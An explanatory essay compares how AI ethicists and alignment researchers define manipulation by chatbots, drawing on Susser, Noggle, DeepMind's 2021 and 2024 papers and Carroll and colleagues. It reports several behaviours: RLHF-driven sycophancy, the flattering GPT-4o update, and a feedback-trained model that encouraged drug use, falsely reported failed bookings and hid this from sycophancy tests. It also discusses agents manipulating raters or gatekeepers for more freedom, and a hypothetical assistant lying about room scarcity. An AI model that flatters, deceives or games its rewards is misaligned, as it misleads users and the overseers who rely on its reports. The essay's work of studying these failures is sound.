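# Joint AI ethics and AI safety research on manipulation by generative AI

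## What manipulation meant to AI ethicists and to alignment researchers

Generative AI systems, such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, produce text, images or speech in reply to what a person types or says. People turn to them for information, advice and comfort, so the systems can change what people believe, want and do. Some of that influence is rational persuasion: the system offers relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence, and the person weighs them. Manipulation, in the loosest sense that most researchers would accept, is influence that bypasses or degrades the person's reasoning. Researchers disagree about how to define it more exactly, partly along professional lines.

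Researchers in the ethics tradition ask what others owe a person who might be manipulated, such as honesty and protection from exploitation. Alignment researchers, who work on getting AI systems to do what their designers intend, ask whether training has given a system goals or habits that nobody wanted. Since 2021, members of both groups, many of them employees of companies that build chatbots, have written about manipulation together.

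### The ethics tradition: hidden influence

In *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019) gave an influential definition of manipulation as influencing people's decisions on purpose and covertly, "by targeting and exploiting their decision-making vulnerabilities". They wrote after the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which a data firm was accused of profiling voters and aiming advertisements at their weaknesses, and they had online advertising and apps in mind more than chatbots.

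Covertness is the main criterion for manipulation. An influence is covert when the target is unaware of it and could not easily discover it by trying to work out what was affecting the decision. The vulnerabilities that manipulation exploits include mental shortcuts that nearly everyone uses, such as letting an initial figure anchor a later judgement, and weaknesses particular to one person, such as a fear or a debt. Susser and colleagues use a doctor's advertisement to illustrate the difference between informing and manipulating. Contact details on a health website only inform. The advertisement becomes manipulative if the doctor is a psychiatrist and the advertiser shows the details only to people it suspects of depression, at the hours when it expects them to feel worst.

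Covertness also distinguishes manipulation from rational persuasion and coercion, which are both done openly. A rational persuader offers reasons that the target can examine, and a coercer removes every acceptable option but one. Lying counts as one kind of manipulation. A guilt trip that the target sees through counts only as attempted manipulation, because people who know about an influence can allow for it when they decide.

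Many philosophers would reject that verdict on the guilt trip. Robert Noggle's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2018, revised March 2026) sorts the existing accounts of manipulation into three families: bypassing reason, trickery and pressure.

Accounts of manipulation as bypassing reason are modeled on subliminal messages, where a flashed image makes someone buy a drink without any thought. Read strictly, such accounts cover hardly anything. Noggle opens with ten everyday tactics, including charm, nagging and emotional blackmail, and none of them shuts off deliberation altogether. If the idea is broadened to any non-rational influence, it includes dressing up for a job interview. Noggle treats the view that manipulation is hidden influence as a more promising version of this account, though Susser and colleagues, who hold that view, place it closest to accounts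 of manipulation as trickery.

Trickery accounts hold that a manipulator gets the target to adopt a false belief, feel a misplaced emotion, or pay attention to the wrong thing. Shakespeare's Iago, who feeds Othello's jealousy, is the standard case. But a teenager who nags for a new phone can be manipulative without deceiving anyone.

Pressure accounts explain the teenager's case well. The manipulator imposes a penalty for refusing that is too small to amount to coercion, like the doctor who makes it plain that he will be upset if the patient declines a drug. These accounts don't explain Iago's manipulation, and most of their defenders claim only that pressure is one form of manipulation among others.

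The obvious fix is to define manipulation as trickery or pressure, as several philosophers have done since the 1970s. Noggle objects that this doesn't explain why two such different things should share a name. In 2025 he proposed that both work by inducing a mistake. Trickery produces a faulty belief or feeling, and pressure produces a choice against the person's own better judgement. He concedes that the claim about pressure may not convince everyone.

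Susser and colleagues argue that manipulation wrongs people, even when it leaves them better off, because it undermines their autonomy, the capacity to make meaningfully independent decisions. Autonomous people can think a choice through and act on the result, and can, on reflection, endorse their motives as their own. Hidden influence undermines both abilities, since it can steer people toward ends they did not choose and for reasons they would not recognise. Someone who secretly steers a friend into exercising and eating well makes the friend healthier but also harms him in one respect, because he no longer understands why he acts as he does. Susser and colleagues allow that a greater benefit, such as saving a life, can justify this harm to the process of deciding. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024), which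 Susser co-wrote with a largely Google team, later distinguished this kind of harm from harmful outcomes.

Critics dispute the link between manipulation and loss of autonomy. Noggle reports the philosopher Sarah Buss's argument that manipulators usually leave their targets to make their own choice, and that courtship would hardly survive without some manipulation. *Autonomy and online manipulation*, a direct reply to Susser and colleagues, argues that a person can be manipulated and remain fully autonomous, so whether a technology reduces autonomy must be tested empirically. If this objection holds, researchers cannot identify a loss of autonomy from a chatbot transcript alone and have to study the users.

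### The alignment tradition: rewarded influence

Definitions of manipulation that require intention are hard to apply to software. Noggle describes an algorithm that tests versions of an app's interface and keeps those that increase purchases or time spent. It may well settle on tactics that we would call manipulative if a person had chosen them. Some philosophers would drop the intention requirement, others would say that the algorithm does something similar to manipulation, and others would blame the designers for taking too little care.

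Alignment researchers have mostly studied manipulation as something that training can produce. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) concentrates on manipulation that no designer intended, and treats incentives as one of four aspects of manipulation, along with intent, covertness and harm. A system has an incentive for a behaviour if the behaviour increases its reward, the numerical score that training pushes it to raise. Suppose a video service trains its recommender, the software that picks what to show next, to maximise viewing time, which the designers hope reflects enjoyment. Viewing time also rises when the recommender draws people into a long series that they finish only because they have already spent hours on it. This gap between what the designers wanted and what they rewarded is a misspecification. The recommender can earn the same reward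 by finding what people like or by changing people so that they are easier to keep watching.

A system with an incentive to manipulate people will not necessarily do so. Carroll and colleagues point out that training may be too short, or the system too weak, for it to discover how. A system that cannot affect people much also gains little by trying.

With chatbots, the reward often comes from human approval, through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). A company starts with a base model, a program trained on a vast body of text to predict how text continues. It trains that model on examples of ideal responses, a step OpenAI includes in an account of its process quoted by the programmer Simon Willison (2025). People then compare pairs of replies to the same message and pick the better one. A separate program, the reward model, learns from these choices to give each reply a score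 that predicts what people would pick. The company then adjusts the chatbot so that high-scoring replies become more likely.

If the people who compare replies tend to like agreement, the reward model will learn to score agreement highly, and the chatbot will learn to agree. Alignment researchers call this sycophancy. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, define it as a tendency to affirm what the user states or implies even when that conflicts with the facts or with sound judgement. Usage varies, and *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models* (2025) notes that one pair of researchers renamed the behaviour "agreeableness bias" between two drafts of the same paper.

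Shapira and colleagues work out when RLHF makes sycophancy worse. In an idealised version of the training, the probability of reply $y$ to message $x$ becomes

$$\pi_\beta(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\beta r(x,y)}$$

where $\pi_{\text{base}}$ is the probability before this training, $r$ is the reward model's score, and $\beta$ measures how hard the training pushes toward high scores. Each reply's old probability gets multiplied by a factor that grows with its score. For a message that contains a false belief, agreement becomes more common exactly when the factor $e^{\beta r}$ is larger, on average, for replies that agree than for replies that correct.

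Training increases endorsement of the false belief only slightly if the base model rarely endorses it. If the base model endorses the belief half the time, agreeing replies score 1, correcting replies score 0, and $\beta$ is 1, the trained model endorses it about 73% of the time. If the base model endorses it only 1% of the time, the same training raises the figure to under 3%.

The evidence that human raters prefer agreement is mixed. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) examined three collections of human comparisons. In Anthropic's collection, raters chose the more agreeable reply 35.5% of the time and the less agreeable one 24.9% of the time, and the rest were ties. The difference shrank to 1.5 percentage points in a collection that sampled raters from five countries to capture diverse values. The preference was often strongest where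 agreement was appropriate, such as when the user was right. Users of the public ranking site Chatbot Arena still favored the agreeable reply by 23.4 points on invalid moral and interpersonal claims, while the five-country raters leaned slightly against it. The paper also found that placing a matching profile of the user just before the question raised inappropriate agreement by about 7 points across 14 models. Flattery therefore earns high ratings from some raters under some instructions, and a company cannot assume that cleaner ratings alone will remove it.

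Direct feedback from users is riskier. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) further trained a safety-trained chatbot on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by another language model. Within a few rounds, it was encouraging drug use in users who wanted encouragement and reporting that a booking had gone through when the booking tool had failed. When only 2% of the simulated users in the therapy conversations rewarded such behaviour, the model learned to recognise them from hints in their background, such as signs of dependence on the chatbot, and gave everyone else sensible advice. It often scored no worse than before on standard tests for sycophancy. Williams and colleagues admit that simulated users are a weak stand-in for real ones, but argue that the result requires only a small minority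 of real people to give feedback of this kind.

### A chatbot that flatters for ratings

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT‑4o, then a model behind ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. The company began withdrawing the update three days later. It had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and Futurism's *Flattening Flattery* quotes OpenAI as saying that this had weakened its primary reward signal. In an earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback.

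For example, a user might tell such a chatbot that she plans to put her savings into a café, with rent higher than any likely takings. The chatbot calls the plan brilliant, and she is pleased and taps the thumbs-up.

An ethicist asks whether a woman was wronged when a chatbot praised her plan for a café. Much of the case fits the definition of manipulation given by Susser and colleagues. She can see the praise but can't easily discover that other people's ratings made it so warm, and her wish for approval is the kind of vulnerability they have in mind. The difficulty is intention, because nobody at the company set out to steer her, and whether a chatbot intends anything is disputed. An account of manipulation as trickery seems to fit better, since she ends up with a false belief about her plan, but the version Noggle published in 1996 still requires an attempt to mislead. An account of manipulation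 as pressure does not fit the case. Her complaint is about how the chatbot influenced her, so it would stand even if the café prospered.

An alignment researcher checks whether training rewarded flattering replies to bad plans more than candid ones, and then changes the reward. The researcher doesn't need to speak to the café owner, and the finding would be the same if she had ignored the praise. The ethicist's complaint would be much the same if the flattery had come from a line in the chatbot's instructions and ratings had played no part.

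There is evidence that flattery of this sort affects people. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, found that 11 leading models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than humans did. In three experiments with 2,405 participants, a single conversation with a sycophantic system made people less willing to take responsibility. These results bear far more on the ethicist's question than on the alignment researcher's, because they show a change in the users but not which part of training produced the flattery.

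### Four tests of joint work

AI ethicists and alignment researchers can coauthor a paper and still answer separate questions. Four tests help determine whether their joint work has brought those questions together.

1. Does it offer one definition without an "either/or"? A paper that calls influence manipulative if it exploits a person or if training rewarded it has stapled two ideas together, and it inherits Noggle's complaint about trickery and pressure. A single idea that covers both would do better. One candidate in the philosophical literature is Michael Klenk's: a manipulator influences people without caring whether the method shows them good reasons. An indifferent person fits that description, and arguably so does an indifferent reward.

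2. Do both sides reach the same verdict on the same case? Carroll and colleagues supply two hard ones. A chatbot may pick up manipulative habits by imitating novels and web pages, with no reward for manipulation anywhere in its training. Here the user has a complaint and a search for bad rewards comes up empty. A program that orders maths exercises to improve learning has a clear incentive to change what students believe, and the students have no complaint at all.

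3. Is there a measurement that both sides accept? Carroll and colleagues found no agreed method in 2023, and they warned that asking people whether a system influenced them may itself prompt a yes. Bhattacharjee and colleagues can score replies for inappropriate agreement with some confidence, since their automated grader matched the majority of human labels on 275 of 299 examples. But they score the reply. An ethicist also needs to know what happened to the reader's reasoning.

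4. Does a decision depend on it? A company decides whether to release a model, restrict it or withdraw it. The concept of manipulation does some work there only if a different finding about manipulation would have led the company to a different decision.

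## Manipulation as a design fault: DeepMind's 2021 paper on language agents

The earliest of the joint papers came from DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, the year before ChatGPT appeared. *Alignment of Language Agents* (Kenton, Everitt and colleagues, 2021) treats manipulation as something that can arise by accident when people build a system that talks. The six researchers' work covers both AI safety and AI ethics. Tom Everitt had studied the mathematics of incentives, and Geoffrey Irving had proposed training AI systems by having them debate each other. Iason Gabriel had written about whose values an AI system should follow, and Laura Weidinger would lead DeepMind's survey of ethical and social risks later that year.

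Kenton and colleagues define a language agent as a machine learning system that can act only by producing text. Most earlier writing on AI safety concerned delegate agents, which carry out tasks for a person, often in the physical world, as a cleaning robot does. They suspect that researchers neglected language agents because text alone seemed unlikely to do much damage. They wanted researchers to pay more attention to these systems because language models such as OpenAI's GPT-3 had just improved sharply and companies can release software faster than robots.

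"Alignment of Language Agents" defines alignment as getting a system to behave as a human wants, then considers whose wants, and which of them, should count. This part of the paper comes from the ethics tradition. Gabriel had compared several possible targets, such as a person's instructions, preferences and well-being, and had leaned towards the values of a society. He also doubted that engineers could solve the technical problem first and leave the moral one for later. The rest of the paper nonetheless uses the designer's intention as its standard, and this choice affects which cases of manipulation it can explain.

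### Three ways to misspecify a language agent

A designer specifies the environment in which a system learns, the reward function that scores it, and the algorithm that changes its behaviour in response to those scores. Misspecification can therefore arise outside the reward function too, and Kenton and colleagues look for it in the data, the training process, and situations that training never covered.

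Rewards count as data in the paper. A chess game can be scored by its result, but no comparable rule exists for a good conversation. Designers therefore reward something they can measure, but the measure misses part of what makes a conversation good. A language agent trained on simulated people may also learn to suit quirks that real people don't share. Williams and colleagues later acknowledged this limitation in their experiment with simulated users.

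Models that learn from web text have a different problem, because nobody has checked the answers they train on. Training treats the last word of a passage as the answer and the words before it as the question. A model that predicts such text well will also predict its falsehoods and prejudices. Designers can filter the text, as OpenAI did for GPT-3, but filters miss things. Text written by models will also end up in later training sets and make later models more confident in the same mistakes.

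The training process can be at fault even when the data are fine. Two standard learning algorithms, Q-learning and SARSA, behave differently when a person sometimes interrupts the system. Q-learning arrives at a policy that ignores the interruptions, and SARSA does not, so a designer who wants them ignored but picks SARSA has misspecified the system. A case closer to manipulation is a question-answering system whose answers can change the world that later determines its score. It may learn to make its predictions come true. For example, a system scored on the accuracy of its forecasts about banks could raise its score by predicting a failure so convincingly that depositors start a run.

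The remaining source is distributional shift, when the system encounters situations unlike those in its training. For example, when asked which colorless green ideas sleep furiously, GPT-3 answered as if the question made sense. A more worrying case is a system that learns its own goal, which happens to match the designer's goal throughout training but departs from it afterwards.

Kenton and colleagues trace manipulation to more than one of these sources. Two forms of it concern them most. In feedback tampering, which arises from the training process, a system learns to manipulate the people who rate it into giving it higher ratings. In the other, the system talks a human gatekeeper into giving it more freedom, such as access to the internet or control of a machine.

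### Deception without intent

The paper takes its definition of deception from a 2005 book on animal communication by Searcy and Nowicki. Suppose a bird gives its flock's hawk alarm when no hawk is near, then eats the seeds that the others abandon. The alarm is deceptive because the other birds register it, they respond in a way that benefits the caller, their response would be appropriate if a hawk were near, and no hawk is. The caller's intentions don't matter. Researchers in animal behaviour call this functional deception and reserve "intentional deception" for a signaller that means to create a false belief.

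Kenton and colleagues adopt the functional definition of deception because it doesn't require them to ascribe intentions to an AI system, which is difficult now and may remain so. Their one change is to include withholding a signal, which Searcy and Nowicki exclude because the animals they study, such as rivals in a fight, have no reason to expect cooperation. People expect cooperation from an AI system that works for them, so an agent can deceive them by staying silent to its own advantage.

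Kenton and colleagues define benefit to a language agent by its training objective. A response benefits the agent if it brings a higher reward or a lower loss, the error score that training tries to reduce. This is easier to determine than benefit in biology, which researchers have to infer from evolutionary fitness, a hard quantity to measure. Kenton and colleagues also allow for a goal the system has learned on its own, inferred from how it behaves in unfamiliar situations.

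Under the benefit condition, a false statement that doesn't benefit the agent is an error rather than deception. This distinction is practical because designers may never remove every cause of error, some of which are chance, but they do decide what the system benefits from. Whether the listener benefits makes no difference, so white lies are deceptive. The reasoning is that people would rather know whether an AI system's statements are true, and that the system should usually be able to help them without lying.

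Kenton and colleagues suggest debate as a remedy for manipulation. Two agents argue before a human judge who picks a winner, and the hope is that refuting a lie is easier than telling one. But a debater earns its reward by convincing the judge, so debate can also reward manipulation, and Kenton and colleagues concede that a simple lie is sometimes more convincing than a complicated truth. They still favour debate because they hope people will mostly find true arguments more convincing.

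### The definition of manipulation and its sources

The paper introduces manipulation with seven tactics adapted from Noggle's entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, including guilt trips, peer pressure and gaslighting, which means making people doubt their own judgement so that they rely on someone else's. It replaces Noggle's example of threatening to withdraw friendship with a language agent threatening to stop talking. An older edition of the entry also includes doing someone a small favour first so that they feel obliged. The paper omits this tactic, although helpful chatbots routinely do small favours for people.

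Kenton and colleagues then define a language agent's communication as manipulative when the human "registers something from a language agent" and responds in a way that "benefits the agent" and results from any of these causes:

- "the human's rational deliberation has been bypassed";
- "the human has adopted a faulty mental state";
- the human is "under pressure, facing a cost from the agent" for not doing as it says.

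All three causes come from the philosophy of manipulation.

The bypassed-deliberation condition for manipulation goes back to Joseph Raz's *The Morality of Freedom* (1986). Kenton and colleagues keep it despite reporting two difficulties. It is unclear what counts as bypassing, and the condition may cover cases that aren't manipulation. Graphic pictures of diseased lungs arguably bypass a smoker's reasoning, yet few people would call them manipulative.

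The idea of a faulty mental state comes from the trickery account of manipulation that Noggle published in 1996. *Interpersonal Manipulation*, which disputes that account, describes it as defining manipulation as an attempt to make people violate what the manipulator thinks are the norms of belief, desire or emotion. The manipulator's own standards therefore determine what counts as a fault. Iago, for example, knows that Othello has no cause for jealousy. The DeepMind definition keeps the faulty mental state but drops the manipulator's opinion, since a language agent may have none, so someone else has to decide which beliefs and feelings are faulty. That is easy for a false statement about hotel rooms but hard for a user's new enthusiasm or new dislike of a colleague. Kenton and colleagues don't adopt Anne Barnhill's earlier requirement that the faulty state typically be against the person's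 interests.

The remaining account in Noggle's survey treats manipulation as pressure, and Kenton and colleagues adopt it with the agent imposing the cost. A chatbot that threatens to end the conversation is pressuring the user in this sense, but one that accurately warns him that the tax office will fine him for filing late is not.

The requirement that manipulation benefit the agent comes from alignment research. As in the definition of deception, it is meant to single out manipulation that the objective rewards. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that philosophers don't normally require a benefit, partly because it is often unclear what a human manipulator gains.

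The DeepMind paper also cites the philosopher Marcia Baron to support leaving intent out. Baron argues that human manipulators need not be aware of any intent to manipulate. But as Carroll and colleagues describe her position, she still requires an intent to achieve some aim, along with recklessness about the means. Her argument thus supports dropping only the intent to manipulate. DeepMind's case for dropping intent altogether rests on its own judgement about machines.

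The definition also does not require covertness, the main criterion for Susser and colleagues. Under it, an agent that openly threatens to withdraw its company manipulates a user who gives in. The definition includes manipulation that benefits the person, because Kenton and colleagues would rather identify every instance first and then decide which ones to prevent. They acknowledge that it may be too broad, since a joke or a thriller can briefly create a false belief, but they think an agent might be excused if it makes clear that it is telling a story. They leave open whether manipulation is always wrong.

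Kenton and colleagues explicitly offer the three causes as alternatives. Noggle's complaint about combining trickery with pressure therefore applies, since nothing explains why these three belong together. All three involve a benefit to the agent, but that is a fact about the system, not the person.

### A booking assistant that earns a reward per upgrade

Suppose a hotel group trains a booking assistant and rewards it with one point each time a guest upgrades to a more expensive room. When the assistant describes the rooms accurately, 10% of guests upgrade. During training it sometimes falsely tells guests that only one of the better rooms is left, and 25% of those guests upgrade. Over a hundred conversations, accurate descriptions earn 10 points and the false claim earns 25, so training makes the false claim more common.

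The false claim that rooms are running out meets the definition of deception if a guest upgrades because of it. She registers the message, and her quick decision benefits the assistant and would be sensible if the claim were true. The claim also meets the definition of manipulation, because she acts on a faulty belief. The pressure condition doesn't apply, because the loss she fears would come from other guests and not from the assistant.

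Small changes to the story alter the verdicts.

| What happens | Deception? | Manipulation? |
|---|---|---|
| False claim; the guest upgrades because of it | Yes | Yes |
| The same, but she is delighted with the room | Yes | Yes |
| False claim; the guest declines | No | No |
| True claim; the guest upgrades | No | Only if haste bypassed her deliberation |
| False claim from an out-of-date room list, by an assistant rewarded only for accuracy | No, an error | No |

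In the third row, the oddest case, 75 of every hundred guests who hear the lie decline the upgrade. Because the assistant gains nothing from their response, it has not deceived or manipulated them under the 2021 definitions, though an ethicist would at least say that it tried.

Of the 25 guests who upgrade, about ten would have done so anyway, assuming the message put nobody off. The false claim changed the decision of the other fifteen, but the hotel can't tell from the transcripts which guests those are. It knows they exist only because it can compare guests who heard the claim with guests who didn't.

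If the hotel group wanted guests to upgrade only when the better room suited them, its reward is misspecified, and the paper explains what went wrong. A second hotel group might use the same assistant and the same reward but want upgrades by any means. Its assistant would be doing what its designers intended, so there would be no misspecification. The definition of manipulation would still apply, and the guests would have the same complaint, but the paper's account of causes would not explain why they were manipulated.

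For the first hotel, the benefit condition does its job, because it points to the thing the designers should change. Suppose they check a fraction $q$ of conversations and deduct $c$ points for each false claim they find. Lying then earns $0.25 - qc$ points per conversation on average, and honesty earns 0.10, so lying no longer pays once

$$qc > 0.15.$$

If one conversation in twenty is checked, the penalty for a false claim has to exceed three points. The assistant might then switch to a true claim that works nearly as well, such as "only one room left at this price." Carroll and colleagues point out that manipulation can rest on true statements, as when someone who wants to keep you off a plane tells you about recent crashes. Unlike a penalty on false claims, the faulty-mental-state condition covers such cases.

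Kenton and colleagues suggest a different check, in which someone other than the user rates the agent's replies, because the user may already be under its influence. In OpenAI's sycophantic update of April 2025, by contrast, the ratings came from the people the chatbot flattered.

### What the paper set aside, and the laboratory's other list

Kenton and colleagues consider only direct, unintended harms that result from a mistake by a system's designers. They name several other problems but leave them to other work: malicious use, accidental misuse, unequal access to the benefits, worse performance for speakers of some languages and dialects, undue trust in systems that sound human, job losses, and disputes about whose values should shape how an agent speaks.

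Much of what interests the ethics tradition about language models is on this list. The paper's most serious omission is undue trust. People who take a chatbot for a knowledgeable friend are easier to manipulate, so trust affects how much reward a manipulative reply can earn. Excluding malicious use is also awkward, because the second hotel's guests can't tell from the conversation whether the designers meant to mislead them.

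*Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* (Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues, 2021), which DeepMind published in December, covers some of the same material. Its 23 contributors include four of the six people who wrote the language agents paper (Weidinger, Gabriel, Kenton and Irving). It lists 21 risks in six areas and places manipulation in two of them.

One entry, under malicious uses, covers manipulation along with fraud and scams. Its example is a fraudster who asks a model to impersonate a relative of the victim and extract her bank details. Weidinger and colleagues also describe a more elaborate technique, in which someone trains a model on a person's past messages, uses it to predict how that person would react to different wordings, and sends the one most likely to work. They compare this to attacks on neural networks whose inner workings are hidden, in which the attackers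 build a similar network and look for tricks likely to work on the original too.

The other entry is under harms from human-computer interaction, and its heading includes exploiting user trust, nudging or manipulation. In its example, someone asks a chatbot what to cook for dinner, and the chatbot replies that it depends on her mood and asks how she feels. The worry is mostly that a system that sounds human or steers the conversation will get people to reveal more private information than they otherwise would. The overview table at the front of the report describes the risk only as obtaining private information, and the word "manipulation" doesn't appear in that area of the table.

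Weidinger and colleagues don't define manipulation in either entry. They mark both risks as anticipated, meaning that researchers still had to establish how likely they were. They cite the language agents paper for the claim that nudging can be an ethical and safety hazard when it is opaque, unintended or harmful. Elsewhere they cite it among work on existential risk and AI safety, which deals with longer-term dangers that their own list leaves out, though Kenton and colleagues had said that they were also considering the systems that existed then.

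The two publications also differ over causes. Weidinger and colleagues discuss the origins of risks in every area except human-computer interaction, covering sources such as training data, the structure of language models and intentional misuse. For human-computer interaction, they say only that the harms stem partly from training objectives and product design. The other paper's account of misspecification would have filled this gap. In 2021 the laboratory had a theory of how manipulation arises in one publication and a description of the people it affects in another, although four people had worked on both.

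The list has stayed in use as a reference for longer. *The AI risk repository* (2024), a database that combines many classifications of AI risk, started from a later version of it, partly because researchers cited it so often. That version has a separate entry for nudging, deception and manipulation under human-computer interaction, still marked as anticipated. *Safety Nudges* (2026) compares its categories with those of Weidinger and colleagues.

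The risk now looks less speculative. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites multiple studies in which products that developers optimised for engagement, such as some AI companions, fostered psychological dependence or reinforced harmful beliefs. This is close to what Kenton and colleagues feared, though the report's section on manipulation deals mainly with deliberate misuse.

### Influence diagrams

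Two years after the DeepMind paper, Carroll and colleagues treated its definition of manipulation as one of many. They described four axes: incentives, intent, covertness and harm. A definition can require any combination of these. The DeepMind definition, by Kenton and colleagues, requires an incentive, meaning a benefit to the agent, but not intent.

Researchers can study incentives with causal influence diagrams, a tool that Everitt had helped develop and that Kenton and colleagues had recommended. A diagram has a node for each decision the system makes, a node for each relevant fact about the world, and a node for the reward, with arrows that run from causes to effects. An instrumental control incentive for some feature $X$ exists when a path leads from the system's decision to its reward through $X$:

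$$\text{decision} \rightarrow \cdots \rightarrow X \rightarrow \cdots \rightarrow \text{reward}$$

In the booking example, the assistant's message affects the guest's belief about the rooms, the belief affects whether she upgrades, and the upgrade produces the reward. Because the message affects the reward through her belief, the assistant has an instrumental control incentive over that belief.

Carroll and colleagues give a similar diagram for a system that recommends posts. The system picks a post based on the user's current state and receives a reward. If it maximises only the next reward, the post's effect on the user's later states does not influence its choice. If it maximises the sum of future rewards, it has an incentive to shape those states so that rewards come more easily. Several large platforms have considered moving to long-term measures, partly to reduce clickbait, but Carroll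 and colleagues warn that this could allow slower manipulation that is harder to detect.

A designer who finds such a path can remove it, for instance by displaying room numbers directly from the hotel's records instead of having the assistant provide them. The designer can also penalise influence, or train the system on a deliberately false model of the world in which its messages don't affect what guests believe.

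The diagram does not distinguish good influence from bad. If the assistant truthfully describes a better view, the path still runs from message to belief to upgrade to reward, so the incentive is the same. Whoever draws the diagram must also judge whether a guest's belief and her preference are separate nodes. Carroll and colleagues found in 2023 that nobody had yet applied the method to language models.

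### Why none of the four axes settles the definition

An incentive to manipulate is neither sufficient nor necessary for manipulation. A system may have the incentive and never act on it, and a system with random parameters could in principle produce a perfectly manipulative speech by chance. An AI system may also represent the world differently from the people who draw the diagram, so it could in effect plan to change someone's mind without representing its plan that way.

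Requiring intent would exclude accidental cases. Carroll and colleagues say that a system has intent if observers can understand it as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour affects some objective, and they add that describing a system this way does not excuse its designers. One of the tests they review requires that the system had alternatives, could observe the result, foresaw that its action would cause the result, and benefited from it. The booking assistant could have told the truth, can see whether the guest upgrades, and earns a point if she does. It is hard to tell whether the assistant foresaw the effect, because a language model has no explicit picture of the world that a researcher can simply read.

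Kenton and other researchers later offered a way around this. They defined agents roughly as systems that would behave differently if their actions had different effects. To test this, someone would stop the false claim from increasing upgrades and then see whether the assistant stopped making it. A chatbot that has stopped learning may not adapt, so the test might have to include its training.

Leaving intent out of the definition also creates a problem. Early in training, an assistant tries messages more or less at random. Suppose it tells a guest that only one room is left, and she believes it and upgrades. The claim was covert, harmful and rewarded, but the assistant made it by chance and may never repeat it. Carroll and colleagues think a definition that counts this as manipulation is too lax.

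Carroll and colleagues come closest to treating covertness as the essential axis. Like Susser and colleagues, they class open influence as persuasion if the person accepts it and coercion if not. That leaves open what people have to know for influence to count as open. The hotel guest knows she is talking to a program and presumably guesses that hotels like upgrades, but she doesn't know how many rooms remain or how the assistant learned to talk about them. Carroll and colleagues don't think any one kind of ignorance will be decisive in every setting.

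Under one proposal, an action harms people if they would have been better off overall without it, so judging harm requires a comparison. The comparison is fairly easy for the hotel guest, because other guests never saw the message. For someone who has used a recommendation system for years, it isn't clear whether "without it" means seeing random posts, seeing the newest posts first, using a competitor's product or using nothing at all. Choosing a baseline also involves a political judgement. People might drift to the left or the right, or become more polarised, with no recommender involved, and treating that drift as neutral would be contentious.

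### Objections to the 2021 definition

Carroll and colleagues direct several objections at Kenton and colleagues by name. In one, they dispute the claim that researchers can tell from the agent's objective whether a person's response benefited it. They argue that the objective alone is often not enough, because a model may learn manipulation by imitating manipulative text.

The objection reveals a tension between the 2021 paper's list of causes and its benefit condition. The list includes misspecified web text, which can explain how a model picks up guilt trips from novels. But a model that has only learned to predict text does not benefit when a user gives in to a guilt trip. Under the benefit condition, its guilt trip therefore counts as an error unless the model has acquired a goal of its own that the user's response serves. The two traditions disagree on this case, and the joint definition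 matches the alignment researchers' view.

The flattered café owner raises a similar problem. If she taps the thumbs-up and the company trains on such ratings, her response benefits the chatbot, so the chatbot has manipulated her. If she closes the window and signs the lease, there may be no benefit and so no manipulation, although the lease is what could ruin her.

Another objection is that the three conditions are hard to assess in practice and too broad. Kenton and colleagues had already conceded that they are too broad. Carroll and colleagues classify the conditions under harm and summarise the pressure condition as "the presence of repercussions", which is looser than the original requirement that the repercussions come from the agent. Classifying the conditions under harm is also debatable, since Kenton and colleagues deliberately include influence that leaves people better off. It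 makes sense only if harm includes process harm, the damage done by the way someone is influenced, whatever the outcome. On that reading, the 2021 paper had adopted the ethics tradition's idea of harm without its moral judgement.

Later definitions have mostly restored what Kenton and colleagues removed. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026), also from DeepMind, describes manipulation as "deliberately circumventing" or weakening a person's capacity to reason, which brings back at least the language of intent. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) defines manipulation by covertness and the exploitation of vulnerabilities, much as Susser and colleagues did in 2019, and leaves open how such influence works when the manipulator is an AI system. *The Siren Song of LLMs* (2025) focuses on what the user loses rather than what the system gains. It looks for replies that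 predictably move people away from interests they have stated or that others can reasonably infer, which would cover the guilt trip learned from a novel and the café owner who never taps a button.

*The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026) comes closest to joining the two traditions when it refers to "covert optimization for an undisclosed objective" that the user has no reason to suspect and hasn't consented to. Alignment researchers are concerned with the optimisation, and ethicists with the secrecy and lack of consent. The description fits the booking assistant that lies about its rooms, and it might also fit one that truthfully reports one room left but never mentions that it earns a point for every upgrade.

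## One definition and two kinds of harm: DeepMind's 2024 paper on persuasion

Zachary Kenton and Tom Everitt, who helped write the 2021 paper on language agents, returned to manipulation in April 2024 with a larger and more mixed group. El-Sayed and colleagues' paper has twenty authors, seventeen of them at Google. The Google staff include Toby Shevlane, who had led a 2023 paper on testing AI models for extreme risks, and Arianna Manzini and Geoff Keeling, who work on AI ethics. The other three are Matija Franklin of University College London and the philosophers Shannon Vallor and Daniel Susser, the latter of whom had helped write the 2019 definition of manipulation as hidden influence.

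The group considered only text, either when a system talks to a person directly or when someone passes on its words unchanged. This includes a campaign message that a chatbot writes for a party to send out, but not general advice on how to win votes.

### A tree of influence

El-Sayed and colleagues arrange the forms of influence as a tree:

- influence
  - coercion
  - exploitation
  - persuasion
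    - rational persuasion
    - manipulation, with deception as a special case

Coercion works through incentives that nobody could resist, such as an imminent threat of bodily harm. Exploitation takes unjust advantage of a person's circumstances. The paper sets both aside because, in 2024, its authors thought AI systems' ability to do either was largely hypothetical. Persuasion shapes a person's beliefs or actions in a way they could, at least in theory, resist. Deception is manipulation that instils a false belief. Other kinds of manipulation don't have to, since someone can play on a person's emotions without telling them anything untrue.

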